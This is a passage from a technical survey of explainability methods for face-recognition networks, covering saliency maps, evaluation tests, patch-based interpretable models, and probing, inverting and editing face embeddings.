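The average score is 0.35, so the four scores differ from it by −0.35, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The visibility of the eyes is 0, 0, 1, 1, which differs from its average of 0.5 by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the two lists of differences position by position and adding the products gives 0.175 + 0.025 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.40. The square roots in the denominator are 1 and about 0.458, so the eyes get a value of 0.40/0.458, or about 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.44 for the nose and −0.22 for the mouth. The pair scores lower on average when the mouth is visible, perhaps because one of the two people is laughing.

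A correlation does not show how much the score changed. If every difference between the four scores were a tenth as large, the correlation for the eyes would still be 0.87. A map can therefore show a clear ranking of the regions even when covering them hardly changes the score, so an investigator should also look at the scores.

CorrRISE then repeats the procedure with the second picture masked and the first left alone. It never masks both at once, because a network can match two unrelated faces when both are masked. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) extends a later version of CorrRISE to searches of a gallery. This version uses 1,000 masks and makes the squares completely black, which worked better than several kinds of partly transparent squares.

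A method could produce convincing maps by always marking the middle of the face. To rule this out, Lu and colleagues replaced the face-recognition network's settings with random numbers, and the maps became meaningless. This shows that the maps depend on what the network has learned, but not that they mark the right places.

Lu and colleagues also made maps for two pairs of strangers whom an ArcFace network had wrongly matched. The maps showed the noses and mouths as similar, though less strongly than in genuine pairs, and no region stood out as dissimilar. The maps narrow down where the likeness is, but they don't show whether the two noses have the same shape or only the same shadow beside them.

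### Using gradients instead of masks

Someone with access to the network itself can avoid hundreds of trials by computing the gradient of the match score, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A computer calculates this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network. But gradients can change sharply from one pixel to the next or shrink almost to nothing on the way back, so maps made directly from them tend to be noisy.

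Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, try to reduce the noise with a method called FGGB. They compute a separate gradient map $G_k$ for each of the $N$ numbers in the first picture's embedding. They ignore the signs, scale all the maps to the same overall size, and add them up with weights that depend on both embeddings, $a$ and $b$:

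$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|G_k|}{\|G_k\|}\Bigl(w_k-\frac{\tau}{N}\Bigr),\qquad w_k=\frac{a_k b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here τ is the match threshold, and $w_k$ is the part of the cosine that comes from position $k$. In the earlier example with a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2), these parts are 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. With a threshold of 0.6, FGGB subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving weights of about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.24, so the third gradient map makes up most of the result. The weights add up to the cosine minus the threshold, which is positive exactly when the system accepts the pair.

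FGGB's formula implies that rotating all of a system's embeddings changes both the weights and the gradient maps, even though every score stays the same. Two systems that give every possible pair the same score could therefore get different FGGB maps. CorrRISE does not have this problem because it uses only the scores.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, adapt a method for attacking networks. They start with a copy $\bar x$ of one picture, $x$, and change it in small steps that lower its similarity score $s$ with the other picture:

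$$\bar x\;\leftarrow\;\bar x-\eta\,\frac{\nabla s}{\max|\nabla s|}$$

The symbol ∇s stands for the gradient of the score. With η at 1/255, the most affected pixel changes by one brightness level in each step. After 500 steps, the researchers subtract the original picture from the altered one, ignore the signs, and blur the result into a map. The pixels that changed most are those that were most useful for breaking the match. To find dissimilar regions, the program changes the picture so that the score rises instead.

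FAME needs no black squares, but a bright spot on its map may mark a place where the network is easy to disturb, even if that place contributed little to the original match. Networks can respond strongly to faint patterns that no person would notice, which is why such attacks work. The blur also hides fine detail. Zhang and Günther show that the map looks noisy without blur, and that with too much blur almost the whole face lights up.

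They also used FAME to test an assumption behind Grad-CAM, a popular family of gradient methods. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, here a 7-by-7 grid, and enlarges it to the size of the picture. This works only if each square depends on the pixels beneath it. In the deeper face networks, squares at the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face, so an enlarged map could mark the forehead when the information came from the nose.

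### Checking the maps

These methods can give different results for the same match. Lu and colleagues show one search in which CorrRISE marked the nose and beard of the top candidate, FGGB marked mainly the nose, and an earlier gradient method called xSSAB marked the eyebrows. All three results look plausible, and people have no independent way of knowing which pixels a network used.

Williford and colleagues created test cases with known answers. They took 561 pictures of 95 people and, for each picture, had software blank out one region at a time and fill it with a plausible substitute. The eight regions included the nose, the mouth, the eyebrows and each half of the face. The altered picture stands for a new person who differs from the real one only in that region. Each map is made from the search image, a real picture of the same person and a picture of the altered "person". A good map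 should mark the altered region.

To score a map, Williford and colleagues copy the pixels it marks from an altered version of the search image into the original, then check whether the network switches to the altered identity. They also count false alarms, which are marked pixels outside the altered region. When the maps were allowed to mark 5% of the pixels outside that region, the best method, DISE, switched the identity in 82% of cases for the deepest network, compared with 63% for excitation backpropagation, an established gradient method. When only 1% was allowed, the figures were 44% and 14%.

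DISE covers two small areas at a time and concentrates on parts of the face that a gradient method has already picked out. Another new method, which relies on the network's internal units, did well on noses but found only 7% of the altered eyebrows at the 1% limit. Williford and colleagues think the network does not represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that uses its internal units cannot separate them either.

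The replaced regions still look like parts of a face, which is a clear advantage over black squares. But the game uses only cases in which changing one region was enough for the network to treat the altered face as a different person. With the match threshold set to accept one impostor pair in 10,000, only 543 of the 3,648 original cases met this and the other requirements for the deepest network. In most cases, the network's outputs for the real and altered faces were too similar. The game therefore tests maps on matches that depend heavily on one region, while many real matches may depend a little on the whole face.

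Deletion and insertion tests need no altered faces, so they are more common. In a deletion test, a program hides a growing share of the pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures the network's accuracy at each step. If the map is good, accuracy falls quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly. The score in both tests is the area under the accuracy curve, from 0 to 100, so a low score is better for deletion and a high score for insertion.

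Lu and colleagues used these tests to compare FGGB with CorrRISE, xSSAB and xFace, which covers the face systematically instead of at random. The table shows their results on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*.

| Method | Similar regions, deletion | Similar regions, insertion | Dissimilar regions, deletion | Dissimilar regions, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | 25.7 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 92.6 |
| xSSAB | 26.0 | 84.5 | 49.7 | 93.4 |
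| CorrRISE | 24.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 89.8 |
| FGGB | 24.2 | 86.3 | 44.0 | 93.4 |

For similar regions, the four methods score almost equally. For dissimilar regions, the two gradient methods get much better deletion scores than the other two. This difference may be misleading, because the test hides pixels in every picture in the collection, so both pictures in a pair end up with black areas. Lu and colleagues warn that a network can match two unrelated faces just because both have black areas. A map could therefore get a good deletion score by producing black areas that look alike.

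Zhang and Günther avoid this by hiding pixels in only one of the two pictures. On pairs of one frontal and one profile picture, with the deepest of their three networks, FAME had a deletion score of 55.8 and an insertion score of 96.2, compared with 56.3 and 96.1 for CorrRISE and 58.7 and 90.9 for FGGB. Zhang and Günther had to rebuild FGGB from its published description, and they found that it often produced no dissimilar regions, which they attribute to its threshold. They also doubt that maps of dissimilar regions make sense for every pair, since it is hard to say which parts of two strangers' faces should differ most.

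The main weakness of all these tests is that a face with black squares on it looks unlike the pictures used in training. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing nose or the sharp black edges that replaced it. This matters for CorrRISE because its masks cover so much of the face. If its ten squares can land anywhere inside the crop, at least one of them covers a pixel at the centre in about three-quarters of the masks. Most of the scores that produce the map therefore come from heavily damaged faces. A deletion test may not reveal the problem, because it damages the pictures in a similar way. Blurring avoids hard edges, but Zhang and Günther point out that modern networks cope well with blur, so a blurred region may still contain the information the experimenter meant to remove.

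### Whether an explanation carries over to other photographs

A region that matters in one match might also matter in the person's other photographs. Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues tested this on seven networks in *Faces in Focus* (2026) to find out which parts of a face someone should hide to stay unrecognised. For each person, they averaged the maps from all pairs of that person's pictures. They then covered the top 1% of pixels in the averaged map, about 125 in a 112 by 112 crop, at the same positions in every picture.

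Without masks, the networks' accuracy on *Labeled Faces in the Wild* was between 95% and 98%. The average fell to 62% with masks based on Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and to 85% with those based on Grad-CAM, but was still 95% with those based on CorrRISE. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ is the only one of their five methods that reliably finds the regions critical to a person's identity.

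However, the comparison gave Grad-CAM++ an advantage. The researchers tried many settings for the gradient methods, including Grad-CAM++, and kept those that reduced accuracy most, but they ran CorrRISE with its published settings because it takes so long to compute. CorrRISE is also meant to explain single pairs, so its failure here doesn't show that its maps for those pairs are wrong. The failure does mean that an investigator who finds a bright patch over the mouth in one match should not conclude that the system generally recognises that person by the mouth.

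The result for Grad-CAM++ may also be weaker evidence about identity than it seems. In an earlier round of the same study, covering the 1% of pixels it ranked highest with black, white, random or average values lowered accuracy to about 77%. Blurring the same pixels left accuracy at 96.6%, almost the same as with no mask. If the network had needed the fine detail in those pixels, blurring should have lowered accuracy. The hard-edged marks themselves may have caused the drop, although a light blur may also have left enough of the original information in place.

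The masks also worked on networks other than the one used to make them. Those made with one FaceNet-type network reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to between 4% and 15% on a collection with large differences in pose. Masks made with two networks trained on computer-generated faces left accuracy at 76% or more. How well a mask worked depended more on the network that produced it than on the network it was used against. Borsukiewicz and colleagues take this as evidence that the same regions are important to different networks. The masks could also be disturbing any network of this general type, whichever regions they covered. Testing masks of the same shape in arbitrary places would help to distinguish these explanations.

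### Editing one feature

With a map of pixels, people have to guess which feature a bright spot represents. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, start with named features instead. Software divides each picture into 13 areas, such as the eyes, the nose and the background, and removes the same area from both pictures. If the similarity score falls, that area had been raising it. A second procedure repeatedly removes whichever area lowers the score most, to find features that matter in combination.

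Removing the same area from both pictures creates the shared black shapes that CorrRISE avoids. Doh and colleagues also correct for size, since a large area affects the score more than a small one. Their formula multiplies the weights from the two pictures, so an area half as large in both gets four times the weight. If an area's effect grew in proportion to its size, this would make small features look more important than they are.

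An editor can instead replace a feature with something believable, such as a bare chin in place of a beard. This avoids the damage that masks do to the picture and tests a cause that people can name. Testing whether beards made two strangers match requires removing both beards. Clean-shaven men match bearded men less often than they match one another, so removing only one beard would add a difference as well as remove a similarity.

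Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues used this approach on a larger scale in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020). They used a neural network to generate series of artificial faces that differed in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone or hair length, and were meant to be otherwise the same. They then tested software that guesses a person's gender on these faces. Its errors appeared to depend on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas a conventional comparison of real photographs had suggested skin colour as a source of errors.

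Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Balakrishnan applied the idea to face recognition in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). Artificial faces belong to nobody, so no record shows whether two pictures are of the same person. The researchers instead collected 555,000 human judgements about identities and attributes for 48,000 pairs. The three networks they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. Because people supplied the correct answers, the test measures agreement with human perception, and people and networks often disagree about which strangers look alike.

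These experiments support a claim about causes only if the edit changes only the intended feature. A generator learns from real photographs, in which beards correlate with age, sex and jaw shape, so removing a beard may also make the man look younger or narrow his chin. The generator also has to fill in the skin that the beard covered.

Researchers can check for some of an edit's unintended effects. Suppose two bearded strangers score 0.55 where the threshold is 0.50, and the score falls to 0.42 once software has removed both beards. To see how much of that drop is due to the beards, researchers can have the software rebuild both pictures with the beards left on. If the score is then 0.44, 0.11 of the 0.13 drop came from the rebuilding. This control would not reveal a change to the chin that happens only when the beard is removed, so researchers also have to measure the other features or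 ask people to compare them. Researchers can also edit the embedding instead of the picture.

### Building the explanation into the system

All the methods so far try to explain a finished network from outside. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against this approach. If a separate explanation matched the original model completely, it could replace the model, so she reasons that it must be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. A saliency map shows where a network responds but not what it does with the information there. Rudin argues that for serious decisions engineers should build models whose reasoning people can follow, and she disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

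Her strongest examples of equal accuracy use tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of previous arrests. Photographs are harder because their individual pixels mean nothing. ProtoPNet, an interpretable design for pictures, compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures. It can recognise only the classes it was trained on, so it is unsuitable for faces of new people.

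Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, found a way around this limit with a network called RRFNet. The program cuts each crop into overlapping patches and runs each patch through the same network separately, so no part of the calculation that turns pixels into numbers sees the whole face. Each patch yields 512 numbers, and the average of all the patches' lists is the embedding. Write $f_i$ for the lists from one picture and $g_j$ for those from the other, with $K$ patches in each. The averages both contain a factor of $1/K$, which cancels when the program computes the cosine:

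$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_i\cdot g_j}{\bigl\|\sum_i f_i\bigr\|\;\bigl\|\sum_j g_j\bigr\|}$$

The similarity score is therefore a sum with one term for every pair of patches, one from each picture. Suppose each picture has two patches and each patch yields two numbers. The first picture's patches give (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's give (1, 1) and (0, 1). The four dot products are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. Summing the patches in each picture gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), each of length √5, so dividing 4 by the product of the lengths gives a score of 4/5, or 0.8. The pair of first patches contributes 2/5, or 0.4, to that score. Rotating all the embeddings would leave these contributions unchanged but would change the weights in FGGB.

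One version uses 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 1,089 pairs, and the other uses five patches of 56 by 56 pixels. Ozturk and colleagues compared both with an ArcFace network that takes the whole crop as input, and also trained separate networks on single patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained on the same collection, including accuracy on Hadrian, the test of faces with and without beards.

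| What the network sees | *Labeled Faces in the Wild* | Hadrian | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crop, 112 × 112 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| Best single patch, 56 × 56 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Best single patch, 28 × 28 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| RRFNet, five patches of 56 × 56 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| RRFNet, 33 patches of 28 × 28 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 95.1 |

Working in patches does not reduce RRFNet's accuracy on these tests, which supports Rudin's view that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate. BagNet, an older design with a similar restriction, averaged only 92.8%. But each test contains only a few thousand pairs, too few to measure how RRFNet would perform at the false match rate of one in a million that a large search requires. Training also took 49 hours for the larger patches and 81 for the smaller ones, compared with 17 for ArcFace. Investigators also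 cannot use the design to explain a match from a system already in use.

The single-patch results also show why covering a region can be a poor way to judge its importance. The best large patch contains a quarter of the crop and the best small one only a sixteenth, yet each is enough to classify most pairs correctly. If several parts of a face are each enough for a match, covering any one of them may barely lower the score, and a map of those changes could make them all look unimportant.

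Using only a small patch from the top corner of the crop, where there is often more hair or background than face, gave the correct answer for 82% of the pairs in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. On Hadrian, which has plain grey backgrounds, the figure was 56%. Hair, clothing at the edge of the picture and traces of the photograph could all have contributed to the higher figure. RRFNet leaves out the four corners.

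Because the score is a sum, RRFNet can produce a saliency map without further experiments. On genuine pairs from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, its maps had a deletion score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for xFace, which needed 2,260 runs of the network for each map. The two results are not fully comparable, because RRFNet's maps explain RRFNet and xFace's explained an ArcFace network. When Ozturk and colleagues blurred the most important regions in impostor pairs, usually the nose and eyes, the match scores dropped sharply.

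In pairs of pictures of the same person from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a patch's closest counterpart in the other picture was at the same position only 46% of the time. For pairs of one frontal and one profile picture, this fell to 20%, largely because turning the head moves the features within the crop. But a patch's contribution to a match may also come from comparing one man's cheek with another man's forehead, and a map that adds up all the comparisons for each patch does not show this.

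A contribution also has to be interpreted against a baseline, just as a similarity score has to be interpreted against a false match rate. If two strangers' nose patches contribute 0.05 to their score, that explains little when most strangers' noses contribute as much. An investigator would have to measure how large this contribution usually is in impostor pairs.

RRFNet passes each patch through a deep network that turns it into 512 unlabelled numbers. Researchers can see exactly how much two nose patches added to a score, but not whether the reason was nostril width, skin texture or the direction of the light.

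## Reading and editing the embedding

Covering or editing parts of a photograph shows which regions affect a match score. The system computes that score from two embeddings alone, so anything in the photographs that affects the score must also affect the embeddings. Researchers investigate what embeddings encode by training classifiers on them, translating them into words or pictures, and breaking them into features that can be strengthened or removed.

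### What classifiers can find

A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a fixed weight, adds the results and gives a positive result if the sum passes a cut-off. Leuner's classifier for sexual orientation worked this way. Because the probe is so simple, its success shows that the information is easy to extract. A classifier with several layers can also find information that the face-recognition network has stored in more complicated ways.

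In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained a multi-layer classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. The pictures came from *Labeled Faces in the Wild* and from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and nobody appeared in both the training and the test pictures. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on people with the attribute and its accuracy on people without it, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of the CelebA results, in per cent.

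| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3 | 90.6 |
| Hat | 95.4 | 92.8 |
| No beard | 92.1 | 90.8 |
| Smiling | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| Big nose | 77.4 | 75.8 |
| Blurry picture | 74.3 | 68.2 |
| Oval face | 63.4 | 61.9 |

Terhörst and colleagues called an attribute easily predictable if the balanced accuracy was above 90%, and predictable if it was above 90% only for the half of the predictions in which the classifier was most confident. By this rule, 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were hardly predictable. The researchers were surprised that hats, glasses and beards were easier to predict than noses and face shapes, since training should teach a network to ignore things that people can change. The labels may be part of the reason, because people agree much more readily on whether someone is wearing a hat than on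 whether a nose is big, and a classifier cannot reliably predict labels that are partly a matter of opinion.

A classifier can also predict an attribute indirectly, through another attribute that correlates with it. The classifier predicted neckties from ArcFace embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 82%, although a crop around the face shows little of a tie. Suppose everyone with a tie is a man, and 40% of the people without one are men. A classifier that uses only the person's sex and predicts "tie" for every man is then right about all the people with ties and 60% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80%.

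A classifier's failure to predict an attribute from an embedding is harder to interpret than its success. As Terhörst and colleagues point out, the information may be absent, it may be too complicated for the classifier, or the training pictures may contain too few examples. The choice of accuracy measure can mislead too. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) also predicted hats in CelebA from ArcFace embeddings, and its balanced accuracy of 92.8% shows that the embeddings contain information about hats. Its plain accuracy of 96.7% would suggest otherwise, since always answering "no hat" gives exactly the same score. Hats are rare in CelebA, so plain accuracy hardly rewards finding them.

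### Information that hardly affects the score

A probe can find information that has almost no influence on a match. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and glasses shift them along one direction. People with glasses have a value of 0.05 along it, and people without glasses have −0.05. If nothing else affects this value, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly, because it can multiply the value by as large a weight as it needs.

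The cosine uses no such weights. This direction adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the cosine when both people wear glasses or neither does, and subtracts 0.0025 when only one does. Glasses would then affect the outcome only in the very closest cases, even though the probe detects them without error.

Li and colleagues used embeddings from the network VGGFace2 to tell whether a person was smiling, and were right for 91.0% of pictures. A classifier given the pictures themselves was right for 92%, and guessing for 50.4%. The embeddings therefore kept nearly all the information about smiling that the classifier could use. But the result does not show how much smiling raises the similarity score between two strangers, which could be 0.001 or 0.1, and an investigator trying to explain a single match needs that figure.

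### Searching face embeddings with words

A probe needs labelled examples of every trait it tests, so somebody has to think of the trait beforehand. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, avoid this by translating face embeddings into those of CLIP, which places pictures and texts in the same space. They run a set of pictures through both networks, so that picture $i$ has a face embedding $a_i$ and a CLIP embedding $c_i$. Then they look for the table of weights $W$ that best predicts one from the other:

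$$W^{*}=\arg\min_W\sum_i\bigl\|(a_i-\mu_a)W-(c_i-\mu_c)\bigr\|^2,\qquad \tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W^{*}+\mu_c$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average face and CLIP embeddings of the training pictures. The first formula gives the weights that minimize the total squared error, as in ordinary linear regression. The second subtracts $\mu_a$ from a new face embedding $a$, applies the weights and adds $\mu_c$ to get $\tilde c$, a prediction of the picture's CLIP embedding. The calculation takes a few seconds, changes neither network and requires no labeled pictures.

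A user can now type "a person wearing eyeglasses" and rank a gallery of face embeddings by their cosine with the embedding of the text. Such a query is close to being a linear probe. If $t$ is the text's embedding, then

$$\tilde c\cdot t=(a-\mu_a)\cdot w+\mu_c\cdot t,\qquad w=W^{*}t$$

so the text supplies the weights $w$ that a probe would otherwise learn from labelled examples. The cosine also divides by the length of $\tilde c$, which makes the ranking slightly different from a true probe's.

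Rubab and colleagues tested nine descriptions of age, sex and ethnicity on the UTKFace collection and 22 descriptions, some of which combined several traits, on CelebA. They scored each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if every face that fits the description comes before every face that does not. A random ranking scores roughly the share of faces that fit. As a ceiling, they searched CLIP's own embeddings of the same pictures. They also used two controls, one that replaced $W^{*}$ with random weights and one that compared the raw face embeddings with the text. AdaFace-ViT, in the table, is a version of AdaFace that uses a transformer, a newer type of network.

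| Embeddings searched | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 0.767 | 0.555 |
| AdaFace-ViT, mapped | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| ArcFace, mapped | 0.733 | 0.457 |
| ArcFace or similar, random weights | 0.289 | 0.202 |
| ArcFace or similar, no map | 0.278 | 0.200 |

The controls clearly rule out an accidental match between the text and face embeddings. With MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on different web pictures, the mapped embeddings scored 0.809 on UTKFace, higher than the 0.795 for the model's own embeddings. Rubab and colleagues suggest this is because the face embeddings leave out background that misleads MetaCLIP.

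The map is less reliable on images unlike those it was fitted on. When the team fitted it on CelebA and used it on UTKFace, the score for ArcFace fell from 0.734 to 0.365, not far above the random control's 0.279. The score for KPRPE, another transformer, fell from 0.761 to 0.610. Putting surveillance images into words would require a map fitted on similar images.

Rubab and colleagues say that the map adds no information about the person, but it can add assumptions about people in general. If most of the middle-aged men in the training pictures wear suits, the best prediction for another middle-aged man's CLIP embedding will lean towards "suit", whatever he is wearing. A description that fits both images in a false match may therefore come from the map's training pictures. Because the map is linear, it also misses anything the face network stores nonlinearly, and it can express only what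 CLIP can. Using the same map, the team picked the right name for well-known people from a list of 500 up to 63% of the time, but this relied on links between names and faces that CLIP had learned from captions.

### Turning an embedding back into a face

Inversion means generating a face image from an embedding. It seems to offer the most direct answer to the question of what a network has kept, because anyone can look at the result. Li and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic portrait $G(z)$. They searched for the list whose portrait has nearly the same embedding as the target $d$, where $E$ is the face-recognition network:

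$$\min_z\;\bigl\|E(G(z))-d\bigr\|^2$$

The program starts from a first guess at $z$, makes the portrait, computes its embedding and changes $z$ a little to reduce the distance. The search often gets stuck when the first guess is poor, so another network supplies it.

These portraits often had the wrong pose and lighting. Li and colleagues therefore predicted the positions of 68 facial landmarks and the overall mix of colours from the embedding, and made the search match these as well. The results looked much more like the original photographs, though a standard measure of image similarity rose only from 0.14 to 0.15. On 84 test photographs, the portraits from this extended search had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the originals, measured with an older network that the search had not used. StyleGAN2 also tends to produce faces that look straight ahead, and sharply turned heads often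 came out less turned than in the originals.

An embedding of 512 numbers cannot determine all 37,632 numbers in a colour crop. Very many pictures have nearly the same embedding, and the generator produces one that resembles its training pictures. If the embedding contains no definite information about the ears, the generator will still produce ears that look as convincing as the rest of the portrait.

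A generator can produce a plausible face even when the portrait reveals nothing about the person, as a control by Rubab and colleagues shows. They mapped face embeddings into the input of two generators that turn CLIP embeddings into pictures. When the mapping had random weights, the generators still produced a plausible face, but it was nearly the same each time and unrelated to the person. With fitted weights, the portraits matched the originals 76 to 83% of the time across seven attributes, including beard, glasses and hair shade, compared with about 60% for random weights.

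Yet the fitted portraits hardly resembled the right person when compared using a face-recognition network. Their average cosine similarity with the originals was between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with 0.08 for photographs of strangers and about 0.5 for two photographs of the same person. Using CLIP's own embeddings gave only slightly better results, at 0.10 to 0.17, so the limit lies mainly in the generators. Because the portraits look realistic and show about the right age, sex and hairstyle, a viewer could easily assume that the nose and jaw are also the person's own.

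If inverting the embeddings of two strangers produces two images of men with a scar on the cheek, the scar may explain the match, or the generator may tend to add scars. Running the search from several starting points would show which details stay the same, and inverting the embeddings of other people would show which details the generator adds to every face. Passing both checks shows only that a detail is present in the embedding. It may have contributed as little to the score as the glasses in the example above.

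### Breaking an embedding into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature $n$ has a fixed direction $d_n$ in the space of embeddings. For each picture, the autoencoder gives the feature a strength $z_n$, which is zero for most features:

$$x\approx\hat x=\sum_n z_n\,d_n$$

Training makes the sum $\hat x$ resemble the embedding $x$ while keeping most strengths at zero. Researchers hope that individual features will then correspond to things people can name, unlike the individual numbers in an embedding.

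Rot, Jutreša and colleagues applied this method to face recognition in *FaceMINT* (2025). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on AdaFace and SwinFace embeddings of the 17 million pictures in the Glint360K collection. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, and a typical picture activated about 200 to 940 of them, depending on the autoencoder.

Two examiners then looked at up to 256 of the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, and named the feature if they agreed on what the pictures had in common. They found features for infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, bindis and older men with beards, among others. But they sampled only 200 features per dictionary, all from those that responded to between one picture in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Rarer features often responded to a single person. Features active in more than a tenth of all pictures almost never showed a recognisable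 pattern, although features that common must be involved in many matches.

In a survey, 89 people described in their own words what the pictures for each of 11 features had in common. At least 95% named the same thing as the examiners for infants, caricatures, bald white men and three other features. Only 25% agreed with the examiners on squinting, 19% on red cheeks and 17% on large foreheads, so some of the names were mostly the examiners' impression. A good name can also be incomplete. The 256 strongest pictures for "bindi" showed only 41 people, and 92 of the pictures showed the same woman, so this feature may respond partly to her face.

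Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, automate the search with CLIP. To find a feature for baldness, they have CLIP compare millions of pictures with phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair". They take the 1,024 pictures that fit baldness best and the 1,024 that fit it worst, and compute a selectivity score for every feature:

$$S_n=r_n^{+}-r_n^{-}$$

Here $r_n^{+}$ is the share of pictures of bald people in which feature $n$ is active, and $r_n^{-}$ is the share of the other pictures in which it is active. A feature active in 922 of the pictures of bald people (90%) and 102 of the others (10%) scores 0.8, and one active equally often in both sets scores zero.

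A feature can score high without responding to baldness itself. A feature for old men, for example, would also be active more often among bald people. Todorov and colleagues therefore take the ten highest-scoring features and look at the 10,000 pictures that activate each most strongly, with no more than one picture per person. They keep a feature only if CLIP classifies at least 80% of these pictures as bald. This removes the feature for old men if enough of the men pictured have hair. It would keep a feature for bald old men, because it doesn't test for other traits the pictures share. CLIP's mistakes about baldness also affect both steps.

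### Strengthening and removing a feature

Once a feature has been named, researchers can edit photographs to change the attribute it matches. Rot and colleagues removed beards, caps, glasses and bindis, and gave hair to bald men. The matching feature usually fell to zero or close to it. The table shows the cosine similarity between each original and its edited version, averaged over 62 photographs for bindis and 16 for each of the other edits.

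| Edit | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Glasses removed | 0.88 |
| Hair added | 0.75 |
| Beard removed | 0.73 |
| Cap removed | 0.68 |
| Bindi removed | 0.58 |

All these averages are far above the match thresholds that Rot and colleagues use, which are 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace. The networks therefore still recognised the people, so a beard is not essential for matching a man to himself. But each edited picture had the same pose, light and expression as its original, which made matching very easy. The loss of 0.27 when a beard is removed would take two strangers who score 0.4 below both thresholds.

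Rot and colleagues also report that most edits reduced the number of active features by only one or two, and conclude that the edit had switched off the named feature and left the rest alone. The count does not support this conclusion, because features can change in strength, or replace one another, without changing how many are active. A similarity of 0.73 means that the embedding turned by 43 degrees, so the edits probably changed a good deal besides the named feature. Removing the bindi, a small mark, changed the embedding most, which suggests that the editing itself caused part of the difference.

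Todorov and colleagues leave the photograph alone and edit the embedding. They shorten or lengthen the feature's direction to length 1, written $\tilde d_n$, multiply it by a chosen strength α, add it to the embedding and bring the result back to length 1:

$$x'(\alpha)=\frac{x+\alpha\,\tilde d_n}{\|x+\alpha\,\tilde d_n\|}$$

To see what the edit did, the researchers turn the new embedding into a picture and have CLIP score it for the attribute, using different phrases from those used to select the feature. With α at 0.4, the baldness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on which of four networks had made the embeddings. For four other attributes, the team used two separately trained generators. Both showed a change in the same direction, though of different sizes, which makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one generator.

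They then compared SCOUT with two image-editing programs, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter. In each cell of the table, the first number is the largest gain in CLIP's score that at least a tenth of the test cases reached, and the second is the similarity to the original embedding at that gain.

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
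| Smiling | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.46 |

SCOUT keeps the embedding much closer to the original than the other two programs do, but the similarities were obtained differently. For the other two, the face-recognition network had to process the edited picture again, and any flaw in that picture could lower the similarity. SCOUT's similarity is calculated directly from the formula. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the embedding, an edit with α at 0.4 always gives a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+0.4^2}$, or 0.93, even if the direction is meaningless. The edited embedding also may not match that of any photograph of the person without hair. When Rot and colleagues changed the hair in real photographs, the similarity fell to 0.75.

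Todorov and colleagues also checked whether edited embeddings still match the right person. For each of the 8,192 features, with α set to 1, they edited the embedding of one picture in each pair. The system missed between 0.20 and 0.33% of genuine pairs before the edits and at most 0.73% after. However, they had set the threshold loosely enough to accept one impostor pair in a hundred, so genuine pairs could lose a lot of similarity and still pass.

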